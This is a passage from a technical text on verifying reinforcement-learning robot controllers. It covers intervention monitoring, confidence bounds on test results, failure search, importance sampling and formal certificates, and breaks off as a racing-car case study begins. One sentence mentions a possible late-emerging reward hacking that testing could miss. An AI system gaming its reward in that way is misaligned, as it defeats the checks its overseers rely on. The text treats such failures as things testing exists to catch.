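Once the system is in service, the filter's record of interventions is one of the best sources of early warning. If the filter works, collisions are rare, but interventions are more common and show where the policy would have gone wrong. Suppose acceptance tests produced 2 interventions per 100 missions and the first 100 missions in service produced 9. If the true rate were still 2 and interventions were independent, 9 or more would occur in only about one in 4,000 sets of 100 missions, so something has probably changed, even if there have been no collisions.

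A high intervention rate also means that the policy controls the system less than its operators may think. In one experiment in *Learning When to Act* (2026), the filter acted on 80.6% of steps. Such a system's clean safety record would mostly be evidence about the filter.

Operators should also check the filter's assumptions. A braking filter can compare expected and measured deceleration. If the vehicle repeatedly slows at 1.5 m/s² when the model predicts 2 m/s², the operator can lower the speed limit before the filter fails. Operators should also monitor the limits of the operating domain, and Senczyszyn and colleagues suggest using tested limits, such as their drone's maximum wind speed. They also warn that shields work poorly against behaviour that nobody foresaw during design. A filter that checks only for collisions would not record an intervention if the vehicle took an unexpected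 detour through unsafe zones, so monitoring should include mission-level results such as exposure, energy use and time to arrive.

Imrie and colleagues extend the log of erroneous behaviour to sequences of states. For the delivery vehicle, a useful entry would include the sensor readings, the command the policy proposed, the command the wheels received and the energy left. That is 53 numbers per step, or about 53 kilobytes for a full 250-step mission at four bytes per number. Storage is therefore no reason to keep only the last few steps, and investigators could compare the failures with complete records of uneventful missions.

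Imrie and colleagues suggest using the log to find the state and action that immediately led to a fault, and then perhaps adding a post-shield to override that action. This works if the mistake comes just before the harm, as when the vehicle turns into an obstacle, but it works less well for exposure limits. If the vehicle enters a narrow gap between unsafe zones at step 60 and passes its 20-step exposure limit at step 95, overriding the command at step 95 would be too late. The investigator should therefore replay the mission in the simulator from successively earlier steps, with a different command each time, to find the last step at which the vehicle could still have stayed within the limit.

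## Testing a trained policy and stating what the tests show

Intervention records and mission logs come from a system already in service. Before deployment, the team has to use a limited number of test runs to judge how often the frozen policy will fail. A score of 60.8% describes only those runs, but the safety argument must include a claim about future missions. How well the score supports that claim depends on how the team chose the runs and how many it made.

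### Which missions the runs stand for

A policy's failure rate depends on the mix of missions it faces, so random runs from one distribution give no direct evidence about its failure rate under another, however many runs there are. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 frozen policies in Safety-Gymnasium, with 10,000 runs per policy in each condition. A run counted as a failure if the policy did not complete its task or exceeded a safety budget. One goal-reaching policy failed on 2.9% of runs, but on 38.9% after the testers added random sensor noise scaled to 5% of each reading's range.

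The delivery vehicle's overall success rate also depends on the mix of missions. The vehicle reached the goal on 60.8% of missions with random placement and 57.6% of those that started near the obstacle. If the first figure is roughly right for missions without a close start, the overall rate drops below the required 60% once close starts make up more than a quarter of deliveries. The operator has to find out how often close starts occur, because this can't be learned from the simulator.

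The usual statistics also assume that runs are independent. GS and colleagues reset the simulator before each episode and drew a new starting state and new noise. Physical trials are harder to keep independent, and *Physical AI* (2026) notes that a shared set-up, a shared operator or continuous operation can make their results correlated.

Repeating the same scenario is another way to overstate the evidence. A frozen DDPG policy normally gives the same output for the same input, so 50 runs of one layout in a deterministic simulator would produce the same result 50 times. Likewise, 500 runs on ten layouts would give only ten independent results. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) applies the same rule to robot hands, judging the evidence for a claim about unfamiliar objects by the number of objects rather than the number of runs.

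### Bounds for the delivery vehicle

A confidence bound allows for luck in the draw of test missions. Suppose $k$ of $n$ independent runs fail. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound, which GS and colleagues use, is the failure rate $p_U$ at which so few failures would occur only 5% of the time:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\,p_U^{\,j}\,(1-p_U)^{n-j}=0.05$$

If a team always calculates its bounds this way, at most 5% of them will be wrong. Subtracting the upper bound on the failure rate from 1 gives the lower bound on the success rate.

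Imrie and colleagues publish percentages without bounds. The table adds one-sided 95% bounds, using the counts that the percentages imply.

| Test | Result | 95% bound | Requirement shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal, internal tests | 602 of 1,000 | At least 57.6% | No (60% needed) |
| Reached the goal, general verification | 304 of 500 | At least 57.1% | No |
| Reached the goal, starts near the obstacle | 144 of 250 | At least 52.2% | No |
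| Hit the obstacle, general verification | 27 of 500 | At most 7.4% | Yes (10% allowed) |
| Hit the obstacle, starts near the obstacle | 19 of 250 | At most 11.0% | No |

None of the tests shows that the vehicle meets the success requirement, not even the two it appeared to pass. Showing this would have taken at least 626 successes in the 1,000 internal missions. The tests show that the vehicle meets the collision requirement for random placement. They do not show this for close starts, because a policy with a true collision rate of 10% on close starts would still have 19 or fewer collisions in 250 missions about 12% of the time.

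The poor result for close starts is also uncertain. A policy with a true success rate of exactly 60% would score 144 or lower about 24% of the time, so the test does not prove that the vehicle falls short of the requirement there. This uncertainty matters little for a safety argument, because the team has to show that the vehicle meets the requirement.

The table omits the internal collision rate of 7.56%, which no whole number of collisions in 1,000 missions can produce. With 76 collisions, the bound would be about 9.1%, and the vehicle would pass. Both internal percentages would fit 900 missions, with 542 successes and 68 collisions, but nothing in the paper suggests that the team dropped 100 missions. Calculating a bound requires the actual counts, so a test report should always give them.

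More runs would narrow the bounds, but they help slowly when a policy is close to its limit. If the true success rate is $p$, the number of runs at which the expected lower bound reaches 60% is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{1.645^2\,p(1-p)}{(p-0.6)^2}$$

For $p = 0.602$ this gives about 162,000 runs, and the vehicle would still pass only about half the time. An 80% chance of passing would take about 370,000 runs. A policy with a true rate of 65% would need only about 600 runs for the same chance, so improving a marginal policy is usually a better use of time than testing it for longer.

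GS and colleagues calculate a similar trade-off between the number of failures observed and the number of runs needed to show, with 90% confidence, that a policy fails at most 5% of the time. With no failures, 45 runs are enough. With ten failures, the test needs 306 runs, and with 100 failures it needs 2,275.

Small tests leave a trained policy's success rate uncertain. Senczyszyn and colleagues' drone succeeded in 19 of 20 runs at 4.5 metres per second, the wind speed they set as its limit. The lower bound on its success rate is 78%, so it could fail on more than one flight in five in that wind.

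Averages need a different calculation. For a quantity between $a$ and $b$, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound on the true mean:

$$\mu \leq \hat{\mu} + (b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{2n}}$$

The vehicle can spend between 0 and 250 steps of a mission in unsafe zones. It averaged 15.51 over 500 missions, and Hoeffding's inequality then gives an upper bound of about 29 steps on the true average, so the published figures do not establish even that the true average is below 20. The inequality allows for the worst possible spread between missions, and the bound would probably be much tighter if the team used the recorded exposure of each mission. GS and colleagues had the same problem with rewards. One policy averaged 21.7 points over 10,000 runs, but they allowed for such a wide range of rewards that the guaranteed average was only −278.

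Making several claims at once requires a further correction, because each bound has its own chance of being wrong. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowed 5% chance of error among the bounds. For three requirements, it raises the vehicle's collision bound in general verification from 7.4% to about 8%, which still passes. In GS and colleagues' tests, the correction changed one result. A driving policy failed on 4.60% of 10,000 runs, against a limit of 5%. After correction for nine noise settings, the bound on its failure rate was 5.10%, so the policy did not pass. Without the correction, the bound would have been about 4.9% and the policy would have passed.

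The vehicle's collision result could go into the assurance argument as: "In Safety-Gymnasium, with objects placed uniformly at random, the frozen policy hits the obstacle on at most 7.4% of missions (95% confidence, 27 collisions in 500 independent runs, none used to choose the policy)." Every part of that sentence is needed, including the statement that none of the runs were used to choose the policy.

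### Choosing the best of several candidates

When developers send the best of several candidates to the verification team, as AMLAS-RL allows, luck tends to inflate that candidate's internal score. Suppose they train ten policies, each with a true success rate of 58%, and test each on its own 1,000 random missions. The scores will have a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points, so the best of the ten will score about 60.4% on average. There is a 67% chance that at least one policy scores the required 60% or more, although none has a true success rate that high.

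Imrie and colleagues do not say how many candidate policies they trained. If they trained only one, the 60.2% from the internal tests has no selection bias. The 500 general verification missions are better evidence in either case, because a separate team ran them after the policy was chosen. Combining them with the internal tests to get a larger sample would bring back any selection bias.

*Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) uses fresh scenarios in the same way, though its robots follow hand-written rules. It runs each shortlisted policy and a reference policy on the same scenarios, counts those where only one of the two succeeds, and corrects the bounds for the number of policies. A policy passes if the evidence supports the claim that its success rate is at most five percentage points below the reference's. This method would suit a team checking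 whether a retrained policy is at least nearly as good as the old one.

Using test results to pick the best point in training causes the same bias. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies in rounds and reported the lowest failure rate from any round. They warn that these figures may be optimistic because they used the test results to choose the rounds.

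Repeated verification can also let a bad policy pass. If developers submit ten versions that are all exactly at the limit, and each takes a fresh test at 95% confidence, there is about a 40% chance that at least one passes. The team can divide the 5% chance of error among the planned attempts, which makes each test harder to pass. Stopping a test as soon as the score looks good also makes a bad policy more likely to pass. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* recommends a confidence sequence for tests that may stop early, which is a bound that stays valid however often the testers look at the results.

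### When failures are rare

One collision in ten missions is an unusually loose limit. For stricter limits, the team would hope to see no failures. If there are none in $n$ runs, the upper bound $p_U$ satisfies $(1-p_U)^n = 0.05$, so the number of runs needed is about three divided by the permitted failure rate.

| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
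|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | About 4,700 |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million | About 4.7 million |

One real vehicle would need more than 28 years to complete three million five-minute missions. CRAX would simulate them in less than 15 minutes at its top speed, but the results would support a claim of a one-in-a-million failure rate only in simulation.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, combine many simulated runs with a few real ones. They repeat each real trial in the simulator and use the average difference as a correction:

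$$\hat{\mu} = \text{average of the simulated scores} + \text{average of (real} - \text{simulated) in the pairs}$$

Suppose a vehicle succeeds on 62% of 10,000 simulated missions. On 100 missions run both ways, it succeeds 63 times in simulation and 58 times in reality. The corrected estimate of its real success rate is 62% − 5% = 57%, and the confidence interval depends heavily on how much the difference between simulated and real results varies from mission to mission.

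Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm that picked up objects. The arm's two policies had learned by imitation, but the calculation uses only their scores. With 60 paired trials and 700 extra simulations, the interval for one policy narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16, which saved over 25% of the trials that hardware testing alone would have needed. For the other policy, the saving was over 20% when real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.59, but there was no saving when the correlation was about −0.05. Savings of this size are useful, but they would not make it practical to support a one-in-a-million claim with hardware tests.

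### Searching for failures

If random missions rarely fail, testers can look for the ones that do. In adaptive stress testing, a second learner controls disturbances such as sensor errors or gusts of wind. It earns reward for making the policy fail and for using disturbances that are likely to occur. In symbols, it looks for the sequence $x_1, \dots, x_T$ that maximises

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t) \quad \text{subject to the run ending in failure}$$

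For the delivery vehicle, this could produce a series of small range errors that together lead to a collision. That series is the most likely route to failure that the search found. Its probability is not the failure rate, because there may be thousands of other routes.

Adversarial search chooses difficult situations more generally. The main obstacle is that a good policy provides few failures to learn from. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, therefore used failures from earlier in the policy's training, when it was worse, to train a network that predicts the chance of failure from each starting condition. Their search drew 1,000 or 10,000 possible starting conditions, ran the policy from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the policy failed.

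The experiments tested the method on a simulated racing car and a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing, with five trained policies for each. The table gives the median number of runs needed to find one failure.

| Task | Random testing | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |

Training the humanoid took just under 300,000 episodes, and random testing would have needed more than that for a 95% chance of seeing a single fall. Rerunning the starting conditions that had caused failures in training often worked well, but it found no failures in one humanoid policy that did fail from other starting conditions.

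Random testing that took Uesato and colleagues 77 hours might now take minutes on a fast simulator, so their speed-ups matter less for failures as common as one in 110,000. The speed-ups still matter for rarer failures and for tests on hardware. The method also depends on early and late policies failing in similar ways, so it could miss a weakness that appears only late in training, such as a new form of reward hacking.

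Newer work chooses test cases differently. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) points out that many search methods look for low reward, which gives little guidance when a well-trained policy earns high reward almost everywhere. It instead prioritises cases using knowledge of how the task tends to go wrong. *DreamTest* (2026) uses a learned model to predict which scenarios will fail before running them in the full simulator. Its evaluation groups failed runs by behaviour, so that slight variations on one crash count as one kind of failure. The number of distinct kinds of failure is often more useful to developers than the total number of failures.

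A search for failures does not measure how often a policy fails in operation. If a search makes the vehicle crash in 40 of the 50 layouts it chose, that does not mean the vehicle crashes on 80% of deliveries. A search that finds no crashes is also hard to interpret, because it may have missed the layouts that cause them. The verification team could check the search by running it on a policy with a known weakness and seeing whether it finds the weakness.

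### Turning a search into a failure rate

Importance sampling makes it possible to test dangerous situations more often and still estimate the true rate. The tester records how likely each situation $x_i$ is in operation, $p(x_i)$, and how likely the test was to choose it, $q(x_i)$. Each failure then counts in proportion to the ratio:

$$\hat{p}_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,c_i$$

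where $c_i$ is 1 if run $i$ failed and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that one delivery in 1,000 has a dangerous layout, but a team uses dangerous layouts in half of its 1,000 test missions. The vehicle fails 50 times, always in a dangerous layout. Each failure has a weight of $0.001/0.5 = 0.002$, so the estimated failure rate is $50 \times 0.002/1{,}000$, or one in 10,000. Without the weights, the estimate would be one in 20.

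The estimate is less precise than it looks. A single failure in an ordinary layout would have a weight of about 2 and raise the estimate to about 21 in 10,000. Five hundred runs without a failure in ordinary layouts rule out only failure rates above 0.6%, so the team can't yet claim a rate close to one in 10,000. Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed only as far as the team can justify testing the rest of the operating domain lightly.

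A search can also miss a whole group of failures. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) gives an example with three separate failure regions, where existing methods can miss the third and give a biased estimate. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) always draws some of its tests from the normal distribution. This limits the size of the weights, which makes it possible to calculate a high-confidence bound as well as an estimate.

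Uesato and colleagues measured how many runs random testing and importance sampling needed to get within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time. For the humanoid, random testing needed 510,000 runs and importance sampling needed 15,000. For driving, random testing needed 11,000 and importance sampling needed 750. They also compared 50 versions of the humanoid policy from different points in training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them and so could not rank them. The version selected using importance sampling was over three times as reliable as the one selected using random testing.

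He and colleagues used the method in 2026 on Go2, a simulated four-legged robot walking over bumps and hollows. From 119,990 weighted runs, they estimated that the original policy failed 3.58 times in 10,000. Ordinary random testing would have produced about 43 failures in that many runs, while the weighted test produced at least 681. Dividing those 681 failures by the number of runs would have overstated the failure rate about 16-fold. After further training and a change to the rule that switches between two policies, the estimate fell to 1.47 in 10,000.

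In their physical test, a robot arm tried to put a banana on a plate 50 times. The estimated failure rate was 3.7%, with a 95% interval from 1.3% to 6.6%. But the trials were weighted so unevenly that, by a standard measure, they gave about as much information as 12 equally weighted ones. The interval also leaves out any error from tuning the switching rule. The result is reasonable evidence that the new system failed less often than the old one, whose estimated failure rate was 11.2%, but weak evidence that the arm fails on fewer than 7% of attempts.

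The four kinds of test therefore support different claims in an assurance argument:

| Test | What the team can claim |
|---|---|
| Random runs from the operating distribution | An upper bound on the failure rate for that distribution |
| Adaptive stress testing | A particular sequence of disturbances causes a failure, and how likely that sequence is |
| Adversarial search | The policy fails in these situations, or a search of this size found no failure |
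| Importance sampling | An estimated failure rate, with a bound if the team recorded the sampling probabilities and limited the weights |

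## Proving properties of a policy in closed loop

Testing covers only individual runs, so it can always miss a failure that lies between two runs that passed. A proof can cover every starting state in a set, including those nobody thought to test. But the proof applies to a mathematical model of the machine, so a safety argument that uses it also needs evidence that the model is right.

### The network alone and the closed loop

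Some proofs cover only the neural network, showing that for every input in one set, the output stays in another. For the delivery vehicle, such a proof might show that whenever the obstacle is less than 0.3 metres ahead, the policy runs both wheels at less than a fifth of full speed. The vehicle could stay within this limit at every step and still hit the obstacle slowly, because the proof doesn't cover how the vehicle moves.

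A closed-loop proof includes the plant, which is the engineers' term for the physical system under control. If the function $f$ gives the next state, the system evolves as

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, \pi(x_t))$$

and the team has to prove that from every starting state in a set $X_0$, the system stays out of the unsafe states for $T$ steps. This is much closer to a safety requirement. It is also much harder to prove, because any looseness in the calculation at one step carries over to the next.

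Verification competitions have used much larger networks in tasks that analyse the network alone than in closed-loop tasks. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report on tools that analyse networks alone. The tasks included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though in some of them only one pixel could change. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, cover a competition on closed-loop systems in which no controller had more than about 1,000 neurons. If a supplier describes a controller as "formally verified", an assessor should ask whether the proof covers the network alone or the closed-loop system.

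### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis calculates, for each step, a set that is certain to contain every state the system could be in:

1. Describe the permitted starting states as a set, such as a box with a range for each variable.
2. Calculate bounds on the network's outputs for all states in the set.
3. Apply the plant's equations to get a set that contains every possible next state.
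4. Check that the new set contains no unsafe states, then repeat from step 2.

The simplest version uses intervals. Suppose a vehicle is heading straight for an obstacle $x$ metres away and must stay at least 0.1 metres from it. Its policy is a network with one neuron, which moves the vehicle forward at each step by

$$u = \max(0,\ 0.5x - 0.1)$$

metres. This "zero or the input, whichever is larger" function is called a ReLU, and many networks use it in every neuron. The next gap is $x - u$.

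The vehicle starts at a distance of between 1.0 and 1.2 metres, so its first movement is between 0.4 and 0.5 metres. Interval arithmetic subtracts the largest movement from the smallest distance and the smallest movement from the largest distance, which gives a new distance of between 0.5 and 0.8 metres.

| Step | Gap by interval arithmetic (m) | True range of gaps (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 to 1.2 | 1.0 to 1.2 |
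| 1 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.2 to 0.65 | 0.4 to 0.45 |
| 3 | −0.025 to 0.65 | 0.3 to 0.325 |

At step 3 the calculated range includes a collision, so the proof fails. The vehicle is safe, though, because its gap shrinks towards 0.2 metres and never falls below that. The calculation paired the smallest gap with the largest movement, which can't happen because the policy moves less when the gap is small. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) notes that early closed-loop tools often had large over-approximation errors.

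Splitting the starting set helps a little. If the team analyses starts from 1.0 to 1.1 metres and from 1.1 to 1.2 metres separately, the smallest calculated gap at step 3 rises to about 0.14 metres, which is acceptable, but both halves then fail at step 4. Splitting also requires much more computation as variables are added. The delivery vehicle's starting layout has 22 position coordinates (for the vehicle, the goal, the obstacle and eight unsafe zones), and halving each coordinate's range once produces about 4.2 million boxes.

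A better remedy is to track how the action depends on the state. The tool bounds each output with linear functions of the inputs instead of plain numbers. In the example, the neuron's input stays positive, so the tool can use the exact expression $u = 0.5x - 0.1$. The next gap is then $0.5x + 0.1$, and the calculated ranges match the true ones. If a neuron's input could be positive or negative, the tool has to enclose the ReLU between two straight lines, which reintroduces some error. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) give the standard lines in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*. For an input $z$ between −1 and 3, the upper line is $0.75z + 0.75$, which allows an output of 0.75 at $z = 0$, where the true output is 0.

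Tools can also work backwards from a target set, calculating which earlier states could lead to it. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines forward and backward analysis and reports that this improves performance.

### Lyapunov and barrier certificates

Reachability analysis normally proves properties only up to the last step analyzed, but a certificate can cover unlimited time. A certificate is a function of the state, and its value changes predictably at each step, so the team only has to check one step ahead from every relevant state.

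A barrier certificate $h$ is zero or positive in a chosen set of safe states and negative in all unsafe ones. The braking filter described earlier used such a function to correct commands, while here the team uses it to check a frozen policy before deployment. In discrete time, one suitable condition is

$$h(f(x,\pi(x))) \geq (1-\alpha)\,h(x) \quad \text{whenever } h(x) \geq 0$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The value can shrink at each step but can't become negative.

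The one-neuron vehicle satisfies the condition with $h = x - 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. If the gap $x$ is at least 0.2 metres, the next gap is $0.5x + 0.1$, so the new $h$ is $0.5x$, which is more than half the old $h$. If the gap is between 0.1 and 0.2 metres, the vehicle stands still and $h$ does not change. This proves that the vehicle never gets closer than 0.1 metres however long it runs, which plain interval arithmetic could not prove for even three steps.

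A vehicle that never moves also satisfies a barrier certificate. To prove that a system settles at a target state $x^*$, engineers use a Lyapunov function $V$, which behaves like a store of energy that runs down:

$$V(x^*) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \text{ elsewhere}, \qquad V(f(x,\pi(x))) \leq (1-\kappa)\,V(x)$$

for some $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. In the example, the target is a gap of 0.2 metres and $V = |x - 0.2|$ halves at every step from any larger gap. From 0.15 metres it stays at 0.05, because the policy never backs away, so the proof does not cover those starts. The set of starting states from which a system does settle is its region of attraction, and a Lyapunov proof identifies part of it.

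For a realistic plant, it is usually hard to write down a suitable $V$ or $h$ by hand. Developers can train a second neural network to act as the certificate, often alongside the policy. Training tries the conditions only at sampled states, so the trained function is just a candidate until a separate check covers the states in between. Li and colleagues describe the check:

1. Combine the plant's equations, the policy and the certificate into one formula $F(x)$ that is positive wherever the condition holds.
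2. Search for a state where $F$ is not positive. If the search finds one, the candidate is wrong, and the developers can add that state to the training data and try again.
3. Calculate a guaranteed lower bound on $F$ over a whole box of states. If the bound is positive, the proof is complete.
4. Otherwise, split the box, discard the pieces where the bound is positive, and split the rest again. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once.
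5. Stop when no pieces remain, a counterexample turns up or time runs out. If time runs out, the result is inconclusive.

A Lyapunov function usually decreases only near the target, in a region where $V$ is below some level $\rho$. That region is rarely a box, but the software accepts only boxes. Li and colleagues therefore check that, for every state $x$ in a surrounding box, either $V(x) \geq \rho$, or $V$ falls by enough and the next state is still inside the box. For systems in continuous time, they also leave out a small region around the target. The proof then shows that the system gets close to the target and stays close, which is enough for most purposes.

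Much recent work aims to make this check faster. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) points out that interval methods often give useless bounds over large regions and uses limits on the function's curvature to discard pieces sooner. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) builds the certificate network so that $V$ is always positive away from the target, which leaves fewer conditions to check. For barrier functions, *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) reports that linear bounds work on much larger networks than general-purpose logic solvers can handle.

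### Supermartingale certificates for random disturbances

Random gusts or wheel slip may raise a certificate's value on a single step even though the system is safe enough overall. A supermartingale, a quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its present value, allows such increases.

Suppose a vehicle is $k$ steps away from hitting an obstacle. It moves one step further away with probability 0.8, and a gust pushes it one step closer with probability 0.2. Let $W(k) = (1/4)^k$. Then the expected next value is

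$$0.8\left(\tfrac14\right)^{k+1} + 0.2\left(\tfrac14\right)^{k-1} = \left(\tfrac14\right)^{k}$$

which equals the present value. At a collision, $k = 0$ and $W = 1$. A standard theorem states that a non-negative supermartingale starting at $w$ has a probability of at most $w$ of ever reaching 1. A vehicle that starts two steps from the obstacle therefore has at most a 1 in 16 chance of ever hitting it, or 6.25%. This would meet the delivery vehicle's 10% limit on collisions. But if gusts came 30% of the time instead of 20%, the chance would be about 18%.

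Proving that the vehicle also arrives requires a stronger condition, that the certificate's expected value falls until the vehicle reaches the goal. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) uses such a certificate to guarantee a probability of at least $1 - 1/\beta$ of reaching the goal without first entering an unsafe state. In the usual form, the certificate is at most 1 at every starting state and at least $\beta$ in every unsafe state. For the delivery vehicle's 60% success requirement, $\beta$ would have to be 2.5. The state would also need to include the remaining energy, with an empty battery counted as unsafe.

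Reinforcement learning already estimates value functions, and Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) prove in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* that, with a suitable reward, a policy's value function can be turned into a certificate. Suppose a policy earns 1 point for every step at the goal and nothing elsewhere, stays at the goal once it arrives, and has its rewards discounted by a factor of 0.95 per step. The value is 20 at the goal, 19 one step away and 18.05 two steps away. Subtracting these values from 20 gives 0, 1 and 1.95, a quantity that falls as the policy approaches the goal.

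The theorem applies only if the policy reaches the goal with probability 1 and the average time it takes is bounded. The delivery vehicle missed the goal on 39% of its general verification missions, so it could not have such a certificate. A trained critic network also only approximates the value function, and someone would still have to check the conditions. Abate and colleagues tested the idea on a finite grid world, where they could calculate the value function by solving equations.

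A certificate can also become invalid if the plant changes, for example after a repair. *VeRecycle* (2025) presents a way to recover guarantees from an existing certificate after such a change and illustrates it on a two-dimensional system.

### How large a system the tools can handle

The closed-loop competition is a useful guide to current limits because its four tools ran on the same hardware and drew on the same twelve tasks. Not every tool attempted every task, and one reported results for only five. That tool's results also rest on a different assumption about the controller's timing. The table shows four of the twelve 2026 tasks.

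| Task | State variables | Control steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor reaches and holds a set height | 12 | 50 | Two tools proved it, in 33 seconds and 58 minutes |
| Robot drives around one obstacle to a goal | 4 | 30 | Proved |
| Cart balances a pole | 4 | 500 | One tool proved it for a smaller set of starts |
| Spacecraft approaches another within a speed limit | 4 | 40 | No tool proved it for the full set of starts |

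Long runs and large sets of starting states are both hard to verify. For the cart, the successful tool cut each starting range to 40% of its original width, which leaves under 3% of the original set. A third tool could complete the quadrotor proof only for starting ranges 100 times narrower than those specified.

The spacecraft's policy came from reinforcement learning and has two layers of 256 neurons. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty of proving the property mainly to the spacecraft's speed limit, which varies with distance. One tool did prove it after halving the range of starting speeds. Across all twelve tasks, the tools solved essentially the same problems as in 2025, although one became several times faster on some of them.

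How a policy was trained affects how easy it is to verify. Of the robot task's two reinforcement-learning controllers, the tool CORA took 412 seconds on the one with standard training and 2.3 seconds on the one whose training allowed for uncertainty in the state. A team that plans to rely on a proof should therefore choose its training method with verification in mind.

A failed proof does not mean that the controller is unsafe. For one of the double-pendulum tasks, CORA could neither prove nor disprove that the controller met its specification, but two other tools proved that it did.

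Some research papers report results beyond those from the competition. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) reports results on systems with up to 72 dimensions and includes hardware tests, but its method trains the networks for certification, so the results may not carry over to an existing policy. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) describes reachability as limited for high-dimensional systems and long runs.

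Learned certificates tend to be small too. The benchmarks for them in VNN-COMP 2025 had between 275 and about 4,000 parameters and at most six inputs. The smallest replaces a simplified quadrotor's equations of motion with a neural network. A proof for that benchmark applies to the approximation, so a team would need separate evidence that the real quadrotor moves the same way.

The delivery vehicle has 48 sensor inputs, while no controller in the 2026 closed-loop competition had more than 12. It also drives for up to 250 steps among ten objects that can be almost anywhere. These tools probably cannot produce a proof that covers its full operating domain. The team might have more success with a narrower claim, such as that the vehicle gets safely away from the obstacle when it starts 0.2 to 0.3 metres away and no unsafe zone is nearby.

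### The delivery vehicle's Markov chain

Imrie and colleagues used a different formal method, probabilistic model checking, which calculates the probability of an event in a system with known random transitions. Engineers describe the system as a Markov chain, a set of states with a fixed probability $P(s,s')$ of moving from each state to each other one. To find the probability $p(s)$ of reaching the goal from state $s$, the software solves

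$$p(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s,s')\,p(s')$$

with $p = 1$ at the goal and $p = 0$ once the mission has failed. Suppose a vehicle has a 30% chance of arriving at the next step and a 10% chance of crashing, and otherwise stays in the same state. Then $p = 0.3 + 0.6p$, so it eventually arrives with probability 0.75.

This answer is exact for the chain, but the chain may not describe the vehicle accurately. Imrie and colleagues estimated the transition probabilities from 5,000 simulated runs of the trained policy. The model check therefore depends on the same kind of data as the random tests, plus the assumption that the simplified state contains everything relevant to what happens next.

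That assumption is doubtful. The state records whether the vehicle is in an unsafe zone, has crashed or has arrived, along with its energy and its distances from the obstacle and an unsafe zone. It leaves out the vehicle's heading and its distance to the goal, so a vehicle about to arrive and one still 2 metres away can be in the same state.

The model check may have added nothing to the published results that a simple count would not give. Energy falls by one unit per step, so the state also shows how far into the mission the vehicle is. Suppose 100 runs start in state A, 60 of them move to state B, and 30 of those then reach the goal. The chain multiplies 0.6 by 0.5 to get 30%, the same as the count. This also holds for longer missions if the team kept every energy level separate and used the observed frequencies unchanged. The reported 60.4% success rate and 5.8% collision rate would then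 be the rates in the 5,000 runs. If the team grouped energy levels together, the results could differ from the counts, but only because of the doubtful assumption.

The single number the software gives is also subject to sampling uncertainty. If 60.4% means 3,020 successes in 5,000 runs, the 95% lower bound is about 59%, too low to establish that the vehicle meets its 60% requirement. The upper bound on the collision rate is about 6.4%, well within the limit.

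The chain could be more useful for questions about particular states, but the answers depend heavily on the simplified state being adequate. Suppose half the vehicles 0.3 metres from the obstacle are driving towards it and crash 20% of the time, while the rest are driving away and never crash. The chain gives all of them a 10% risk. The team could test the chain by comparing its results for close starts with those of the 250 targeted missions.

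The printed formulas need correcting too. Besides swapping the codes for a collision and arrival, they omit the operator for "eventually". The formula for exposure counts unsafe steps until the vehicle reaches a target state. PRISM, the software the team used, gives an infinite answer to such a question if some runs never reach the target. About 40% of missions never reach the goal, and most never end in a collision, so the reported 17.52 steps presumably came from a different formula. A version that matches the intended meaning would be

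$$\mathcal{P}_{\geq 0.6}[\mathrm{F}\ m=3], \qquad \mathcal{P}_{\leq 0.1}[\mathrm{F}\ m=2], \qquad \mathcal{R}^{\text{unsafe}}_{=?}[\mathrm{C}^{\leq 250}]$$

where $m = 3$ is arrival, $m = 2$ is a collision, F means "eventually" and $\mathrm{C}^{\leq 250}$ adds up unsafe steps over the first 250. The published definition of arrival also requires a distance of exactly zero from the goal, which a simulated vehicle would almost never achieve. An assessor should ask for the model file that the team actually ran.

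### A verified racing car on a real track

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, tested their verified controllers on hardware, which few verification studies do. They trained neural networks to steer a small racing car around a right-angled bend in a hallway using only LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. The car ran at constant throttle, with a top speed of about 2.4 metres per second.

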